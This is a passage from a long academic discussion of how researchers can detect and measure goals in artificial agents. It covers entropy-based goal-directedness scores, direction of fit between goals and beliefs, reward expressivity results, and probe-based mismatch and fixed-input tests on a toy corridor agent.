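Dennett's criterion can be made into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. For every level of success that an agent could have, the method constructs the most random policy that achieves that level, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actual choices, and compares its predictions with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, this gives:

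MEG = average of [log(probability that the best model gave to the chosen action) − log(1/n)]

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the score measures how well the utility function predicts behaviour in either direction.

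A good policy can get a low score if its goal is easy, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would do well. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid with a cliff as they widened the goal from one square to four. The score with respect to the actual reward was 37.8 for one square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the goal widened. When they had an algorithm search for the utility function that best explained the same policies, the resulting score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one in the reward predicted them better.

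The score depends only on the policy and the environment, so the planner and the table in the corridor get the same score. Computing the score only on CoinRun's training levels would not have exposed the failure there either, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end coincide on those levels. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A high score therefore can't show that a goal is final.

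They also acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes, and that it may be misleadingly low if the researcher leaves out the variable the agent is steering. Any policy without randomness can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they think scoring a language model on the text it outputs would give little insight. Computing the score also requires being able to run various policies in the environment.

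Langosco and colleagues used a related test, which compares how probable a path is for something pursuing a goal and for something following arbitrary rules. They applied it to paths generated by a procedure, not a trained agent, that picked the shortest route to a fixed square where the goal used to be. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that these paths came from a goal-directed agent. This classification was correct by the test's own standard, but it did not show whether a learned goal had produced the paths.

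### The argument that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural and internal methods of measuring goal-directedness both depend on hidden assumptions, for example that researchers can list an agent's possible goals in advance. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

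MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero whenever the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. One of their examples is a grid with no cheese, where every movement is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random counts as optimal. They acknowledge the proof in a footnote, but answer that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The objection fails because a score of zero means that attributing the goal predicts the mouse's movements no better than guessing.

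Their objection about granularity is stronger. Before calculating anything, a researcher has to decide whether to describe the mouse as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or any cheese that it can eat now. Langosco and colleagues ran into this problem with an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. "Yellow line" had seemed a precise enough description until they offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. But the experiment also shows that such questions can have answers if the rival descriptions predict different behaviour in a situation that researchers can set up.

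Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent. If two mice each adjust to what the other will do, the calculations quickly become intractable. That is a serious practical limit, although a second agent with a fixed policy could presumably count as part of the environment.

One argument against looking for goals in an agent's internals comes from an experiment on small linear classifiers. Researchers trained up to 1,000 of them, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a classifier's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. The researchers infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

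The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The classifiers sort data points and do not act, so it is doubtful that they had goals. The probe also read weights, whereas an agent's current goal may show up only in the activity of its units. When the self-touching robot chooses to touch its chest instead of its shoulder, a different selector unit turns on, but no weight needs to change. And if someone trained two such robots separately, unit 12 could stand for the chest in one and the forearm in the other. A probe trained on the first robot would then fail on the second, even though each robot's goals could be read separately. The argument does show that a researcher should not expect a probe to transfer between agents without testing it.

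Rajcic and Søgaard make a better point with research showing that mouse brains track progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. An artificial agent might work the same way, in which case the first check should come out negative even though the agent is good at its task.

Rajcic and Søgaard's general conclusion does not follow from the need for assumptions. They say that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up on objective measurement, but Dennett holds that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, while the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". Once a researcher has fixed the variables and the situations, anyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that researchers should state those choices.

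### When an attributed goal is enough

An attributed goal is enough to predict what an agent will do in situations like those where the attribution has already worked. For example, we can predict that a thermostat will turn the heating on tonight without opening it up. An attributed goal can also be enough to find a fault, as when researchers discovered the CoinRun agent's fault by moving the coin.

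We need to ask which goals are the agent's own when a decision about the agent depends on something its observed behaviour leaves open. This happens when the agent will face situations that nobody can test in advance, when someone wants to change its goal by editing its internal states, or when it may have a goal that it has had no occasion to act on.

Before looking inside the agent, a researcher should write down the rival explanations, including one in which the agent has no goal, and look for a situation where they predict different actions. The researcher should also estimate how often the agent would succeed by accident. In the corridor, moving the door to the left-hand end would distinguish an agent that heads for the door from one that fetches the key and then always goes right. But if someone had extended the table to cover that case, only examining the internals would distinguish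 the agent that uses the table from the planner.

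## Telling a goal from a description or a prediction of the world

An agent can represent an open door internally without having the open door as a goal. The first of the four conditions requires a goal to refer to a future state. This rules out the corridor agent's record of where the key is, but not its forecast that the door will open once the key turns, which is also about the future. In a competent agent, the forecast and the goal may have the same content, because the agent expects the door to be open in ten steps when it is on its way to open the door.

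A goal differs from a description or prediction in its direction of fit. Descriptions and predictions are meant to match the world, whereas the world is meant to change to match a goal. This idea is easy to illustrate but hard to define.

### The shopper and the detective

The best-known illustration comes from section 32 of Anscombe's philosophical study *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but they differ in where the mistake lies if a list and the purchases disagree. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it, whereas if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

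Anscombe also distinguishes intentions from predictions by how the speaker would justify them. A prediction needs evidence that the thing will happen, whereas an intention needs reasons for doing it. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, although the grammar is the same.

Most artificial agents cannot justify their goals or predictions, but the two should still respond to different information. Suppose an agent predicts that turning a key will open a door, and wants the door open only to fetch a lamp from the room behind it. Evidence that the lock has jammed should weaken the prediction. Learning that the lamp is elsewhere should remove the goal, but it has no bearing on whether turning the key would open the door.

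Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, retold the story with bacon and pork chops and used the term "direction of fit" for the difference between the lists. In his classification of speech acts, assertions and descriptions have to match the world, while requests, commands and promises are attempts to get the world to match the words. He treats time separately. Predictions have to concern the future, while reports can concern the past or present. "The door will be open by noon" can therefore be a prediction or a promise, since both refer to the future and differ only in direction of fit. Philosophers have since applied the distinction to mental states, giving beliefs the same direction of fit as the detective's list and desires the same as the shopper's.

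### Defining direction of fit without assuming a purpose

Searle explains that the purpose of the shopper's list is to get the world to match the words, and that the man is "supposed to" make his actions fit it. Appealing to purpose is harmless for a shopping list, because the people who write and use it have purposes. It doesn't help us identify goals inside an artificial agent, because it defines a goal as a representation whose purpose is to get the world to match it, which assumes the kind of purpose we are trying to find.

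The usual solution is to distinguish goals from descriptions and predictions by what does happen when a representation and the world do not match, rather than by what is supposed to happen. Suppose the agent detects a mismatch. If the representation then changes to match the world, it is working as a description or a prediction. If the representation stays the same and the agent acts in ways that tend to make the world match it, it is working as a goal.

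This functional definition still relies on the agent detecting a mismatch, and whatever detects it must itself describe the world. An engineer can manage this problem in a machine by starting at the sensors and tracing which internal states change when the scene changes.

Malfunctions are a more serious problem. If a sensor jams, the agent's record of the key's position will stay the same wherever the key goes, but that doesn't make the record a goal. To count as a goal under the definition, a representation has to both persist through a mismatch and lead to action that reduces it. Even then, the definition omits an idea central to Anscombe's example, that a mismatch means one side is mistaken. This omission seems acceptable when deciding which states of a machine are goals, provided that the decision is based on many mismatches rather than one.

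### The mismatch test in the corridor

The definition suggests an experiment in which a researcher makes the world differ from the representation, in a way the agent can sense, and then observes both the representation and the agent's behaviour. Reading the representation requires access to the agent's internal activity, for example through a probe. In the corridor, three disturbances should be enough to distinguish the agent's record, forecast and goal.

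| Disturbance | Record of the key's position | Forecast that turning the key opens the door | Goal of an open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the key to another square | Changes to the new square | Stays the same | Stays the same, and the agent walks to the new square |
| Someone changes the lock, so that the key turns but the door stays shut | Stays the same | Weakens | Stays the same, and the agent tries something else |
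| Someone opens the door from the other side | Stays the same | Stays the same | The world now matches, and the agent stops going for the key |

The last disturbance removes a mismatch, so that the door is already open. An agent that still goes for the key may have been after the key all along, or may be following a habit.

An agent may act after a failed forecast only to improve its forecast. If the door stays shut, for example, it may turn the key again to find out how the new lock works. This could be misread as persistence in opening the door, but an agent that was only investigating would be just as ready to try a key it expected to fail, and it would stop trying once it could predict the result.

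An agent may also drop a goal that it judges impossible, which can look like revising a belief. The two differ in what replaces the old representation. When the detective crosses out "butter", he writes down what the man actually bought. A shopper who finds that the shop has no butter may cross it out too, but he does not replace it with whatever happens to be in his basket. Similarly, an agent that gives up on opening the door should not end up with a shut door as its goal.

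If an agent does nothing, this is only weak evidence that it lacks a particular goal, because it may not know any action that would help achieve it.

Finally, in an agent that usually succeeds, the forecast of an open door and the goal of an open door will occur together, so a probe trained on ordinary runs could be detecting either one. A researcher can use two other situations to distinguish them. In one, a timer is about to open the door while the agent is switching on a lamp, so the agent has the forecast but not the goal. In the other, the agent keeps trying to open a door it has never managed to open, so it should have the goal without a confident forecast.

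### Representations that describe and direct at once

Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) describes representations that have both directions of fit. A bee's dance, for example, both describes where nectar is and sends other bees there. When the chair of a meeting announces that it is adjourned, this tells people that the meeting is over and also gets them to leave. An agent has to combine a purely descriptive representation with a goal before either can guide action. Pushmi-pullyu representations are simpler to use because they don't require this step.

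Suppose a simple corridor agent has one internal signal for the direction of the key, and this signal also drives its legs. If someone moves the key, the signal changes, as a description should. The agent then moves in the new direction, as it would if it had a goal. The mismatch test correctly classifies the signal as both a description and a goal. Under the four conditions, however, the signal is not a goal, because it represents where the key is now rather than the future state of having it.

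The researcher can also check whether the agent can register the key's direction without walking towards it, for instance when it already has another key. If it can, something else determines whether it walks, and that is a better place to look for a goal.

Human intentions are harder to classify because, as Millikan suggests, they probably both direct our actions and describe our future, so that we can make further plans. An artificial planner might work the same way. Its representation of having the key in three steps would direct it to the key and also let it work out what to do next. If the key then turns out to be stuck to the floor, we should expect the agent to revise its expectation and to pull harder. Despite the revision, the representation still counts as a goal if the agent also acts to make it true.

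Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the category of pushmi-pullyu representations may be too broad to be useful. Teleosemantics, the family of theories to which Millikan's belongs, explains what a representation is about by its function. According to Artiga, the core of these theories, combined with the claim that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, implies that all representations are. That would be a problem for teleosemantics, but the mismatch test doesn't depend on it. If someone moves the key while the agent is busy with the lamp, the record of the key's position changes but the agent's behaviour doesn't, so at that moment, at least, the record is only a description.

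### Goals to keep or avoid a state

In the examples so far, the world did not match the goal at the start. But an agent can also have the goal of keeping an open door open. Mannella and colleagues write of accomplishing a goal, which fits this case badly.

The first condition can include such goals if "future" means only that the goal covers some time still to come, whether or not it requires a change from the present. At eleven o'clock, the goal of keeping the door open until noon is about the future, even though the door is already open.

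Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, give each type of goal its own reward function. For a maintenance goal, the agent receives the higher of two rewards whenever the distance between the current state and the desired state is below a threshold:

reward = σ if distance(current state, desired state) < ρ, and φ otherwise, where φ < σ

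The agent needs to act only when the state drifts beyond the threshold ρ, and the task may never end. An avoidance goal rewards the agent for increasing its distance from an unwanted state. An achievement goal rewards a particular change from one moment to the next, such as both wheels speeding up.

A maintenance goal may already match the world, so the researcher has to create a mismatch to test for it. If someone pushes the door shut, an agent with the goal of keeping it open should open it again, while an agent that only had the goal of getting it open once may have moved on. An agent with a good world model may even prevent the mismatch. If it wedges the door as soon as a draught starts, the researcher will never see the door shut, but the wedge is evidence of the goal.

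Avoidance adds a third possible result to the test. An agent with the goal of keeping an alarm silent may represent the alarm sounding, and then act to stop the world from matching that representation. Avoiding the alarm is logically equivalent to maintaining silence, but a researcher who finds the representation, sees that it affects behaviour and assumes that every goal is something to bring about will wrongly conclude that the agent's goal is to make the alarm sound. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness also does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

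Dhakan and colleagues tested their reward functions on a simulated wheeled robot in a square walled arena. They chose twelve target states, each a combination of wheel speeds, heading and sensor readings, and trained the robot to maintain, approach or avoid each one, in ten runs of 25,000 steps. One target was to move forward at high speed in a certain direction, and the robot was in this state for about 493 steps per run. The walls worked as a natural mismatch test, because the robot lost the state whenever it reached one and had to learn to turn round and get it back.

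A perfect record of avoiding something is poor evidence of a goal if the agent would rarely or never have encountered it anyway. The robot that Dhakan and colleagues trained never failed to avoid three of the twelve states, but when they trained it to maintain those same three, it hardly ever got into them. For one of the three, they could not think of any robot position that would produce the required sensor readings.

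It is also unclear whether the trained robot represents the state that it restores. The reward function makes the comparison with the desired state. The learning algorithm then learns a value for each action in each situation, and the robot can choose actions by these values without consulting the desired state. Behaviour that passes the mismatch test therefore doesn't show that the robot represents the desired state, and the researcher still has to find the representation.

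### What the content of a goal can be

"The door is open" is a simple goal, but goals can have more complicated contents. Abel and Ho compare the languages that researchers have used to write them down. The main options look like this in the corridor:

| Format | Example | What it can specify |
|---|---|---|
| One state | The agent is on square 5 with the key in hand and the door open | Every detail, including ones that may not matter |
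| A set of states | Any situation in which the door is open | Which details matter |
| A logical condition over time | Open the door, then put the key back, and never set off the alarm | Order and history |
| A reward function | 10 for opening the door, minus 1 for every step | Trade-offs between outcomes |
| A program | Count the doors opened, and double the count if the lamp was on throughout | Almost any rule for scoring a run |

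The mismatch test suits the first three formats because the world can match or fail to match them. A reward function only ranks some outcomes above others. If an agent represents its goal as a reward function, the researcher can offer it a better outcome, such as a shorter route to the door, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Different formats can also express nearly the same goal. Abel and Ho give the example of eating out less and cooking at home more. The second is easier to plan with, because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the places to avoid. We may therefore be able to infer from an agent's behaviour roughly what its goal requires, but not how the agent represents it.

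According to Abel and Ho, logical descriptions of single states can express about as much as ordinary reward functions, while conditions over time and programs can express more. Greater expressive power can make planning harder, however. With an ordinary reward function, an agent can use dynamic programming, an efficient method that calculates how good each state is from the states that can follow it.

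### Goals that no ordinary reward function can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in some environments, a designer can choose a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on earlier events. It expresses the designer's choice if all the acceptable policies have the same expected total reward from the starting state, with later rewards discounted, and every other policy has less.

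A small example shows why. Suppose an agent passes lamp A and then lamp B, and sets each one to red or green. The state records only which lamp the agent is at. The designer wants the lamps to have different colours and doesn't mind which is which. Write A(red) for the reward for choosing red at lamp A, and so on, with any discount already included. The four policies earn:

- red, then green: A(red) + B(green)
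- green, then red: A(green) + B(red)
- red, then red: A(red) + B(red)
- green, then green: A(green) + B(green)

The first two totals belong to the acceptable policies and the last two to the unacceptable ones. Each pair adds up to A(red) + A(green) + B(red) + B(green), so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer chooses. This simplifies an example by Abel and colleagues, in which the agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

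*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. If two policies are optimal for a Markov reward function, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. A Markov reward function therefore also can't express "always go in the same direction", because a mixture of always going left and always going up changes direction. DeepMind (2021) illustrated the theorem with the task of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

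Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, reward functions could express only some of the sets. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function for a given set or reports that none exists.

The original theorem establishes only that some finite environments have sets of acceptable policies that no reward function can express. Abel and Ho informally restate it as holding for every finite environment, but that version fails when an agent has just one state and two actions, because a reward function can then express every possible set of acceptable policies. The result also depends on what counts as a state. If the state at lamp B includes the colour of lamp A, a reward of 1 for choosing the other colour solves the problem. *Settling the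 Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that a simple procedure for constructing states can resolve one of the counterexamples.

Using more than one number for the reward also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several dimensions can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the lamp example, one number could count red choices and another green choices, and the designer could require at least one of each.

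So the theorem limits what one notation can express, not which goals an agent can have. An agent that remembers the colour of lamp A can aim for two different colours. But no reward function that ignores the past will fit its behaviour, so a researcher who tries only such functions might wrongly conclude that the agent has no goal.

### A goal as a model of how the world should be

*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes representing a goal as a goal-model, which is the same type of thing as a world model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The proposal draws on predictive processing, a theory in which beliefs and goals are both models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Ngo thinks that goal-models, unlike utility functions, make it possible to talk about the distance between a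 belief and a goal, and about moving towards the goal.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function scores every possible world, usually based on a few simple features. A goal-model represents one ideal in detail and may give little guidance far from it. An architect might know how every part of a cathedral should fit together without being able to score two bad cathedrals. A rocket fixed on a target corrects its course without calculating how bad a miss on either side would be.

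Ngo calls the idea still inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world model is. Even so, the proposal makes direction of fit more important. If an agent has two models of the same type, one of the world as it is and one of the world as it should be, a researcher can't tell them apart by their content or format and has to find out which one changes in response to evidence. This agrees with Castelfranchi's view that the same image can serve as a belief or a goal.

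A comment on Ngo's essay describes a system that makes the distinction even less clear. A decision transformer is a network trained to predict recorded behaviour, for example in video games. To use it as an agent, someone enters a desired outcome, such as winning, as if it were a fact, and the network generates the actions it predicts would accompany that outcome. The entry "win" has the form of a description, but nothing in the system revises it when the game is going badly, so it passes half of the mismatch test automatically, as a jammed sensor would. Whether it works as a goal depends on whether the actions tend to produce a win. According to the comment, the system often does a decent job but doesn't reliably produce the action most likely to lead to the outcome.

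### Goals that determine which states an agent distinguishes

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes. This reverses the order we have assumed so far, in which an agent first represents the world and then treats some of the states it represents as goals. They take inspiration from the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects together, as cups for instance, because they serve the same purpose.

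They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions. Since the same behaviour can have different results, they work with probability distributions over experiences. A goal g is a preference ordering over these distributions, and A ≽_g B means that A is at least as good as B for that goal. If A ≽_g B and B ≽_g A, the two are equivalent, written A ~_g B. A telic state is a class of distributions that are all equivalent in this sense. The complete set of telic states for the goal is

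S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

where Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over finite experiences, and the slash means that we divide this set into classes of equivalents.

In their example, six routes lead to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they divide into those that pass a café and those that don't. In the corridor, two very different walks belong to the same telic state if each has a 90% chance of ending with an open door and only that chance matters.

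This is a plausible account of why agents ignore some differences, but it does not remove the need for direction of fit. Suppose one agent wants a door open and another wants it shut, and the second agent's preference ordering is the reverse of the first's. Both orderings produce the same telic states, because two things that are ranked equally remain equal when the ordering is reversed. The telic states therefore show which differences matter to an agent, but only the ordering shows which outcomes it prefers.

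The theory that Amir, Niv and Langdon present in *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023) also depends on a description of the world, because it assumes that the agent has a model of its environment. They keep this model fixed for simplicity and acknowledge that they take a set of possible observations and actions for granted. They applied the theory to rats choosing between two wells of sugary liquid, and the goals that best fitted the rats' choices gave more weight to short delays and large amounts than goals fitted to random choices did. This shows that the theory can describe preferences, but not whether the rats represented only the differences that mattered to their goals.

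If the theory is right about some artificial agents, it affects how researchers should run the mismatch test. An agent may track the key's position when its goal is to open the door but not when its goal is to switch on the lamp. A probe trained to read that position would then work only under the first goal, and someone might mistake what it reads for the goal itself. Researchers can check for this by giving the agent several goals and moving the key while it pursues each one.

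## Checking that the representation can be active when its state is absent

Suppose the corridor agent has a detector that turns on only when the agent sees an open door. The detector is off while the door is shut, so it can't cause the agent to fetch the key. A representation that directs the agent towards opening the door has to be active while the door is shut. The second condition therefore requires that the agent can activate the representation when the state it represents is absent.

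This check excludes reflexes, which respond to something present. A robot that reverses whenever its bumper touches a wall will end up clear of the wall, but the contact causes the movement, so no part of the robot has to represent being clear of the wall.

A detector that is off can still affect behaviour. A robot could wander until its charger detector came on and then stop. It would usually find the charger this way without representing it during the search. But this works only if the robot never looks for anything else. If it also had a detector for keys, both detectors would be off during every search, and something else would have to determine which one should end the search.

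### Thinking about what is absent

In 1911, Franz Brentano wrote that if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He had changed his mind since 1874, when he wrote that every mental phenomenon involves the "intentional inexistence" of an object. Philosophers often trace the idea that a mental state can be about something absent to this earlier work, but Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that many readers have misunderstood the phrase. According to Crane, it meant that the object exists in the mental act, and it had nothing to do with objects that don't exist.

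*Intentionality and Reference* (Taieb 2017) quotes an objection that Brentano raised to his own earlier view. If the objects of our thoughts existed only in our minds, a man who promised to marry would be promising to marry something in his mind, yet he keeps his word by marrying a real person. The same objection applies to goals, because if the object of an agent's goal were an open door inside the agent, the agent would succeed as soon as it had the goal.

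*Doing without representing?* (Clark and Toribio, 1994) argues that some tasks need representations, including reasoning about absent, non-existent or merely possible states of affairs. Other researchers had explained the behaviour of simple, insect-like agents without representations, but the paper argues that such explanations would not extend to these "representation-hungry" problems. A robot that follows a wall can sense the wall at every moment, but an agent that has to fetch a key from another room gets no signal from the key until it enters that room.

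An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by marking its surroundings, for instance with a chalk arrow pointing to the key. Some philosophers still hope to explain the harder cases without representations. Clark and Toribio's argument applies to more than goals, since an agent that plans a route around an obstacle it can't see has to represent the obstacle.

### Internal models that run without input

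Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes how a physical system could represent something that its senses are not reporting. He proposes that the brain contains emulators, circuits that mimic the body. An emulator receives a copy of each command that the brain sends to the muscles, and predicts what the senses will report as a result. Normally it runs alongside the body, and the senses correct it. In the simplest case, the correction works like this:

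estimate = prediction + gain × (sensed value − prediction)

The gain is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the senses are more reliable than the prediction. Suppose the corridor agent predicts that its last step has brought it to 3.0 metres along the corridor, but its sensors measure 3.4 metres. With a gain of 0.5, it estimates its position as 3.2 metres. With a gain of 0, it keeps its prediction of 3.0 metres whatever the sensors measure. If it also blocks the commands to its legs, it can simulate a whole walk without taking a step.

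Grush thinks that people imagine movements in this way. Imagined movements take about as long as real ones and involve many of the same motor areas of the brain. He acknowledges that this evidence also fits a rival theory, in which activity in those motor areas is enough by itself. One of his reasons for preferring emulators is that people whose limb was paralysed before they lost it often can't move their phantom limb, while people without prior paralysis often can. On his account, the emulator learned during the paralysis to predict that commands to the limb would have no effect. This is suggestive, but he took the pattern from a colleague's personal communication and says that it has exceptions.

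An emulator that runs without sensory input represents absent states, but that doesn't make them goals. In Grush's scheme, a separate controller takes the goal state as input and works out which commands would bring it about, while the emulator takes commands and works out their results. Either may represent an arm posture the body is not yet in, so meeting the second condition doesn't distinguish a goal from an imagined outcome.

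### One stimulus, several actions

Mannella and colleagues give two arguments for goals that an agent can activate internally. One is that an agent may have to learn several actions that start from the same sensory state.

Suppose the corridor agent can be in ten situations, on any of five squares and with or without the key. A table that links each situation to an action has ten entries and allows one response per situation. Now suppose the agent has four possible goals: holding the key, opening the door, switching on a lamp at the left end and ringing a bell at the right end. The table then needs 10 × 4 = 40 entries. Two of its ten rows would look like this:

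| Situation | Hold the key | Open the door | Switch on the lamp | Ring the bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3, no key | Go left | Go left | Go left | Go right |
| Square 3, with key | Stay | Go right | Go left | Go right |

The agent's surroundings determine the row, so something else has to determine the column. It could be as simple as a switch with four positions. Whether a switch position stands for an open door depends on how the rest of the agent uses it, for example whether another part compares it with what the agent sees and registers success when the door opens.

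The argument from Mannella and colleagues supports having an internal signal for the goal, whether or not the agent can predict anything. They present it as a problem for model-free learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error without a world model. This seems too strong, because trial and error can also train a goal-conditioned policy, which fills in all forty entries if it also receives the goal as input.

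A defender of stimulus-response learning could reply that the entries in a ten-entry table might be probabilities. The agent would then sometimes go left from square 3 and sometimes right, so it could practise both. The second argument applies even to a table of probabilities. Once an agent has learned several actions, it should be able to recall a particular one at will, whatever it is sensing at the time, but such a table would produce the required action only by luck.

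The robot's demonstration doesn't fully support the phrase "at will", because the researchers switched its goals on by hand. Mannella and colleagues also concede that a purely reactive system could recall different skills if something outside it supplied a pointer to each one. Someone defending a purely reactive account could count the goal signal as another stimulus, and Mannella and colleagues come close to this when they describe goals as internally generated stimuli. Whether the signal is called a stimulus matters little, provided that it is inside the agent and can change while the surroundings stay the same.

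### The fixed-input test

The two arguments suggest a test in which a researcher holds the agent's input fixed, varies its internal state and looks for the representation before the outcome occurs. Psychologists tend to do the reverse. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) point out in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* that experimenters usually try to remove people's own goals, impose others and then study responses to different stimuli. In their view, this has led researchers to underestimate how much goals drive behaviour.

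In the corridor, the researcher could put the agent on square 3 with the key in hand, out of sight of the door, the lamp and the bell. Before each trial, a sign tells the agent which of the four goals to pursue. The researcher removes the sign, waits, and records the agent's internal activity before it moves. If each goal comes up equally often, a probe given only the agent's current input would be right 25% of the time, because that input is always the same. A probe that does much better when given the internal activity must be using information that the agent has kept.

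The researcher has to remove the sign saying "door", because an agent that heads for the door only while the sign is visible may just be responding to the sign. The researcher also has to reset the agent's starting posture and anything else it can sense, since a slight lean to the right could serve as a cue to its goal.

Many agents have learned only one task, so their goal can't be varied in this way. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square of the board, they trained probes to read from the network's activity whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own steps. The probes therefore had to find information about events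 that had not yet happened.

As a control, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on a symbolic description of the board. The probes on the network's activity did far better, even when they read the activity at only one square and had just 160 adjustable numbers. This makes it unlikely that the probes were computing the agent's moves themselves. But the control doesn't show that the plan could differ while the board stayed the same, because each control probe received only one square or a small patch of the board, whereas the network's activity at a square can carry information from elsewhere. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that it could. They changed the plan inside the network and got the agent to form and carry out a plan they had chosen.

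### What else the test can pick up

The most common mistake is to run a probe while the target is in view. For example, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded the approximate location of the goal square from the activity of an agent that could see the whole grid, so the probe may have detected what the agent saw rather than its goal. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the target. If that is impossible, they can leave the target in view and give the agent a different task. If the probe can still decode the target, it is detecting what the agent sees.

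Memory is harder to exclude, because a memory also persists after the input is gone. An agent that has just read "lamp" on a sign may remember the word without having the lamp as a goal. The researcher can then cancel that sign with a second one that says "door". If a probe for the lamp goal still responds after the agent has set off for the door, the probe is detecting a memory of the first sign.

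Another control is to give the agent a goal it has never seen achieved, such as having the lamp on and the door open at the same time. The agent can't remember that combination, though it may remember each part. This control can't be used on the self-touching robot, because all its goals come from touches it has already felt.

Predictions can also pass this check, because an agent that plans by working out the results of different actions will represent many absent states, most of which it will never try to bring about. It may consider ringing the bell, predict that this would wake someone, and decide against it. A probe for the bell would respond while the agent considered this, although the bell was silent and out of sight. Recording throughout planning should help, because the outcomes the agent considers come and go while the goal it is planning for stays active. The researcher still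 needs the mismatch test to separate the goal from a confident forecast of success.

### Fixed set-points and goals already achieved

A thermostat's set-point seems to be a counterexample to the condition. If it is permanently set to 21 degrees, nothing ever activates it, yet it controls the boiler whenever the room is cold.

The objection depends on what "activate" means. If it means switching something on, a permanent set-point fails the test. But reflexes were excluded because they depend on what is present, and the set-point doesn't. It has its effect while the room is at 15 degrees, when the state it specifies is absent. It therefore seems better to count a representation as active whenever it is affecting other parts of the agent, which lets the set-point pass. The set-point can't give way to another goal and return later, but by the argument from recall, only agents with several goals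 need that ability.

The objection does reveal a limit of the fixed-input test. A network that has only had one task might have its target built into its weights, with no pattern of activity that turns on for this goal and off for another. The researcher would then have nothing to vary, but the network could still have a goal. The researcher would instead have to look for a part of the network that works as a set-point and change it directly.

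When a goal's state already holds, an active representation of that state doesn't show that the agent has the goal. An agent with the goal of keeping a door open has an active representation of an open door while the door is open, but so does an agent that merely sees it. According to Taieb, Brentano held that a thought is directed at its object in the same way whether or not the object exists. When the object does exist, there is also a second relation, a kind of similarity between the thinker and the object. Similarly, a goal can represent an open door whether the door is open or shut, and when the door is open, its match with the representation is an additional fact. The mismatch test can show which kind of representation the agent has.

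A goal also does not have to be active all the time. O'Reilly and colleagues propose that people always have at least one active goal. Distant goals, they propose, are latent and have to be translated into nearer ones, which people can usually achieve within hours or a few days. For example, someone who wants to learn Italian does not need to have that goal active while looking for a parking space.

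The condition requires only that the representation can be active when its state is absent, so one clear case is enough to meet it. Repeated failures to find a case may only mean that the researcher never created the right circumstances. But the activation has to come from the agent's own operation, either unprompted or after an instruction. A researcher with access to a network can force almost any unit on, including the detector for open doors, so forcing that detector on while the door is shut doesn't show that the agent could have activated it itself.

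## Checking that the representation commits the agent and controls what it does

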